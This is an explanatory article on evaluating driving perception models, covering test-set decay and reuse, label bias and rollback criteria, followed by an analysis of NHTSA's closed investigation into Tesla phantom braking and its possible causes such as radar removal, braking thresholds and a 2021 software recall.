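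*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses to approve a release. One criterion sets different minimum scores for different groups of traffic conflicts and compares the system with a benchmark for driver behaviour in each scenario. Another compares predicted collision rates with those of earlier releases. A third covers improper stops and slowing, so a car that kept braking for shadows could fail even if it never caused a collision. The document doesn't include Waymo's limits, so outsiders can't judge from it how strict they are.

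### How the checks fail

A permanent test set gradually becomes less representative of the roads where the model is used. Its images may come from a camera that the company no longer uses, or from a city with few trees. The engineer can add new images every year, but should report the results on them separately, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model. To judge how many kinds of dangerous scenario it may still be missing, Waymo considers how often it discovers new ones. Similarly, a test set is out of date if drivers keep reporting types of shadow that it doesn't include.

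Reusing a test set also makes its scores less trustworthy. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly modified models and tested them on the same small data set. The measured AUC rose well above the models' true performance. A method called Thresholdout, which limits what each test reveals and adds noise to the result, reduced this bias but made the scores less precise.

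Renggli and colleagues propose counting how often a team uses a test set, replacing the set when it reaches its limit, and giving the old one to the developers. They also distinguish the team that owns the test from the one that builds the model. With one new model a day, a limit of 32 uses would last about a month. In a talk published by the MLOps Community, the self-driving truck company Kodiak said it releases software about 30 times a day. Some of those releases may not contain a retrained model, but if they all did, a limit of 32 would last about a day.

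A permanent test set can't follow the replacement rule, because it has to check every version for the same error. A failure still means that the model gets those images wrong, but a pass becomes weaker evidence that the error is fixed each time developers tune a model against the set. Before each release, the engineer should also test the model on a fresh sample of the same kind of image.

Comparing the two scores can also help reveal whether test images have leaked into the training set. If a model gets 99% of the permanent shadow images right but only 85% of the fresh ones, a leak may be the cause. This can happen without anyone copying a file, for example when one frame of a video becomes a test image and the next frame goes into training. Splitting the data by drive and location prevents this more reliably than splitting it by image.

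Using an old model's predictions as test labels can make a better model look worse. Suppose the current road model labels 1,000 test images and gets 40 of them wrong. Measured against its own labels, it scores 100%. A new model that corrects all 40 errors and makes no others scores 96%, with 40 apparent negative flips and no positive ones.

Labeling with a larger model helps only if that model doesn't share the fault. Tesla's labels came from people, older radar sensors and neural networks too large to run in a car. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in their reference labels tend to coincide with the device's errors. For the permanent test sets, people should check every label, ideally with evidence that the road model doesn't use, such as radar or a later video frame.

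### After release

Tests before release predict how a model will perform, but only use on the road can confirm the prediction. Favarò and colleagues make this distinction for Waymo's safety estimates, which the company checks against data from cars in service. After releasing the road model, the team should keep sampling and labelling images of clear roads with shadows, and compare the results with the limits it set before training. The sample has to include images where the model detected nothing unusual, or the team won't find the obstacles the model missed.

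Complaints are a useful warning, but their number also depends on publicity. NHTSA (2026) noted that complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas coincided with events such as a recall and media reports. Publicity doesn't affect a model's error rate on a random sample of shadow images.

The FDA also asks whether manufacturers have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. The engineer should write down these criteria before release, along with the other limits, and keep the previous model ready to run. If the team has since released a new camera or changed the image processing, it should test the old model with those changes before switching back, because the old model's scores no longer apply.

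## Shadows and Tesla's phantom braking

On 29 June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a four-year investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly with nothing in front of them. Owners call this phantom braking, and many reported it on sunny roads with shadows. The case looks so much like the invented road model that it is easy to assume the same history: a network learned to treat shadows as obstacles, Tesla fixed it, and a later update brought the error back. To establish that, someone would have to show four things:

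1. The camera network reacted to the shadow, not to something else in the scene.
2. It had learned to do so from a correlation in its training images.
3. An earlier version handled the same scenes correctly.
4. The later version failed because of its training, not because of some other change to the car.

The public record contains some evidence for the first and very little for the other three.

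### What NHTSA found

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) summarized its closed phantom braking case in *ODI Resume* (2026), which covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically described traveling at highway speed with adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system on, then losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. They saw no vehicle ahead in their lane and usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. NHTSA identified no collisions.

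| Date | Event | Complaints to NHTSA so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tesla starts building these models without radar | |
| October 2021 | Tesla recalls a faulty software update | |
| End of 2021 | | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | NHTSA opens the investigation | 314 |
| February and March 2022 | Tesla releases two updates aimed at the slowdowns | |
| 4 May 2022 | NHTSA sends Tesla its first list of questions | 758 |

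Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the case closed. By then the owners of about 25,900 cars, roughly one in 27, had complained to Tesla, NHTSA or both.

The opening summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), gives slightly different figures of 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The closing summary's table counts each car once, which may explain its lower number of complaints. Tesla probably went on selling 2022 models after the case opened, which would have added to the number of cars. Unlike the closing summary, the opening summary doesn't mention shadows. Drivers had told NHTSA that the braking could happen "at random".

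NHTSA closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", which is a judgement about severity. Its closing summary doesn't name a learned cue as the cause or settle on any other single cause. The agency also wrote that closing the case doesn't mean it found the cars free of safety defects.

### Shadows in the complaints

Many complaints from sunny roads with shadows would be unsurprising if much highway driving took place on such roads. What matters is whether slowdowns were more frequent there, mile for mile:

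relative rate = (share of complaints with shadows / share of miles with shadows) / (share of complaints without / share of miles without).

Suppose 60% of complaints involved shadows. If 60% of the miles driven did too, complaints per mile were the same with and without shadows, and the 60% figure is no evidence that shadows cause phantom braking. If only 30% of the miles did, complaints per mile were (0.6 / 0.3) / (0.4 / 0.7) = 3.5 times as high with shadows as without, and shadows are a serious candidate for the cause. NHTSA published neither share.

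Even a rate of 3.5 wouldn't show that the network had learned a shortcut, because strong sun also causes glare and reflections, and a dark band across a road can look like an object. The complaints probably have more than one cause. In The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), several owners describe cars that braked for oncoming trucks on two-lane roads, and one driver's car slowed from 25 to 15 mph for a plastic bag. The trucks and the bag were real objects, so those errors were about whether an object was in the way or worth braking for.

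NHTSA considered shadows a possible cause. NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla in a letter of 4 May 2022 for its tests of interference such as "shadow patterns, horizon glare", and for tests involving metal bridges, large trucks and dirty cameras. The closing summary contains no results from such tests.

### Radar and braking thresholds

In its closing summary, NHTSA comes closest to identifying a cause when it discusses radar. Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition".

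Removing radar could have increased phantom braking even if the camera network stayed the same. Suppose the network mistakes 1 shadow in 1,000 for an obstacle, the radar wrongly reports an obstacle in 1 case in 100, and the two errors are independent. A car that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle will brake for 1 shadow in 100,000. Without radar, it will brake for 1 in 1,000, a hundred times as often. These numbers are only an illustration, because NHTSA doesn't describe how Tesla combined the two sensors. But they show that a shadow cue and the removal of radar can both be part of the explanation. The network could have relied on shadows for years while the radar prevented most of the resulting false braking.

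The timing fits less well, because Tesla began building these models without radar in May 2021, but NHTSA dates the rise in complaints to November. The Washington Post counted 34 complaints in the 22 months before November, about 1.5 a month, then 107 in three months, about 36 a month. A growing number of cars without radar should have produced a more gradual rise. Something else probably changed in the autumn, either the software or drivers' willingness to complain.

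One possible explanation is the braking threshold, the confidence the system needs before it slows the car. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that phantom braking happens when developers set this threshold badly, and that relying on one type of sensor makes it harder to be sure. If the network gives a shadowed road an obstacle score of 0.35, the car brakes with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.4. An update that changes only the threshold can therefore make phantom braking appear or disappear.

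The two updates in early 2022 might have worked this way, but NHTSA says only that they targeted "aspects of the subject system programming that affect unexpected deceleration", which could mean a new threshold, a retrained network or both. Raising the threshold would leave any shortcut in place, and the error would return if a later network gave the same road a score of 0.45. A higher threshold would also make the car slower to react to real obstacles. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* suggested that Tesla might already be suppressing automatic braking while Autopilot was on, possibly to avoid phantom braking.

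### What complaint numbers can show

Complaints depend on drivers as well as cars:

complaints = miles driven with the system on × slowdowns per mile × share of slowdowns that drivers report.

Publicity raises the last factor. NHTSA received 215 complaints in the 47 days between the end of 2021 and 16 February 2022, or 4.6 a day. It received another 444 in the next 77 days, to 4 May, or 5.8 a day, even though Tesla had released both updates by the end of March. Publicity could explain this rise even if the updates worked. The opening of the investigation was news, and NHTSA found it to be one of the events that coincided with complaints. Owners could also report slowdowns from months before.

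Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because the slowdowns were real. Tesla's earlier answers included an investigation that had classified 148 video clips as false positive slowdowns, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024). It is still unknown how often such slowdowns happened per mile, or whether that rate rose in November 2021.

The later decline is good news but hard to interpret. The updates may have reduced phantom braking, or improvements over the next three years may have. Some drivers may also have stopped reporting a familiar nuisance or stopped using the system. One owner told NHTSA that his wife had asked him not to use cruise control or Autopilot while she was in the car.

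The claim that Tesla had fixed phantom braking once before is even weaker. Vice's *More Phantom Braking in Teslas* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the problem would be "fixed" in October 2020. When complaints rose a year later, Vice linked them to software update 2021.40, though only some cars with the update seemed to be affected. The article describes the fault as having returned, but also says the 2020 fix may never have worked. Even if it did work, the rise in complaints doesn't show that a network got worse, because Tesla had removed the radar from new cars in between.

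Of the four explanations, the removal of radar has the most direct support, because NHTSA saw signs of it in Tesla's own data. Publicity very likely increased the number of complaints. A learned shadow cue is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly drivers' descriptions of the scene. A changed threshold would explain a sudden rise after an update, but there is no direct public evidence of one. There is a much weaker case that Tesla removed a shadow shortcut and then reintroduced it than that a shadow cue exists, because nobody has shown that an earlier network succeeded on scenes where a later one failed.

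### The October 2021 recall

One episode of false braking certainly followed an update. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 2021.36.5.2 to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software, and the next morning they began reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla recalled the update (recall number 21V-846).

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla attributed the phantom braking to a communication fault between two chips in the car. One chip could be in a low-power sleep state while the car was parked, and the two could lose contact when the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on one of the chips then ran less consistently than they should. With other vehicles nearby, this could produce negative values for an object's velocity, which could trigger the brakes.

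In this account, the networks produced wrong outputs because the software around them ran them badly, not because of their training. The same trained weights could have worked perfectly on the previous software version. The fault was a software regression rather than a learned shortcut, but someone who knew only that an update had caused neural networks to make false detections could easily have confused the two.

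The evidence about this fault is also much better than for phantom braking, although it comes from Tesla. By the evening of 24 October, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction. They tested the correction overnight, could no longer reproduce the fault, and began releasing the correction the next day. Meanwhile, Tesla cancelled the faulty update on cars that hadn't installed it, and returned others to an earlier version or switched off their collision warnings and emergency braking. In December, Tesla put the final count at 11,728 cars and 39 customer reports, with no known crashes.

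The recall can't explain most of the later complaints. It involved fewer than 12,000 cars, all of which had the corrected software by 12 November 2021. It also concerned emergency braking, which sounds a chime and shows a message on the display. When NHTSA closed the larger case, it treated phantom braking as a separate fault in the cruise-control and driver-assistance systems. Complaints may still confuse the two, since a driver whose car brakes suddenly may not know which system applied the brakes.

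### The glare investigation

NHTSA's other investigation of Tesla's cameras, into the crashes in glare and dust mentioned earlier, is still open. The problem in those crashes is lost visibility rather than a misleading cue.

The errors are also opposite, since phantom braking is a response to an obstacle that isn't there, whereas in the crashes NHTSA reviewed in the second case, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. That description comes from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) of 18 March, which upgraded the second investigation to an engineering analysis. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which says this stage typically precedes a recall.

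Tesla introduced its software for detecting degraded camera views in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar. It started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the degradation from glare, but NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

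Removing radar may have contributed to both problems. Low sun can cause long shadows and glare in the same scene, so a complaint about sudden braking on a sunny road doesn't show which of the two caused it.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

Someone with access to Tesla's records could distinguish the explanations fairly easily, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Obstacle score on the same clip, old and new networks | Slowdowns per mile in the cars' logs |
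|---|---|---|
| Shadow shortcut returned after retraining | Higher with the new network, and falls when an editor removes the shadow | Rise when the new network arrives, mainly on shadowed roads |
| Removal of radar | Can be the same | Higher in cars without radar |
| Lower braking threshold | The same | Rise when the new threshold arrives |
| Publicity | The same | No change |

To show whether the network reacts to shadows, researchers would first need paired images. They could compare clips from real incidents with copies that have the shadow edited out, using a control for the effects of the editing tool, and with footage of the same stretch of road under cloud.

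The engineer would then need both versions of the network, and the threshold and radar data that each car used. Swapping one part at a time shows which change caused the problem. Suppose the old system brakes wrongly on 5 of 1,000 shadowed stretches of clear road and the new one on 50. If the old network with the new threshold brakes wrongly on 6, and the new network with the old threshold on 48, the new network caused the increase.

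The 148 clips would be useful here, but they aren't a fair test by themselves because Tesla selected them for being failures. Suppose two equally good versions share only half of their errors. On 148 clips where the first version braked wrongly, the second would brake wrongly on about 74 and appear to have halved the problem. The comparison also needs clips chosen at random, or failures from each version.

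The training data for each version would show whether a bad network had learned a shortcut. If shadows appeared with obstacles in 50% of the old images and 86% of the new ones, that would be strong evidence of a shortcut, especially if restoring the balance and retraining with several random seeds removed the error each time.

NHTSA asked for much of this information. In its 2022 letter, it asked for the distance each car had driven with the system on, which would allow it to calculate incidents per mile. It also asked for the software version, any video and the target the car had detected in each incident. In a letter of 17 May 2024, NHTSA (2024) asked for the release date, purpose and expected effectiveness of every software version from May 2021 to December 2023. But its questions about the 148 clips covered speed, duration and deceleration, which measure the severity of a slowdown, not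 its cause. NHTSA did not specifically ask for the training images or copies of the networks in any of the three letters.
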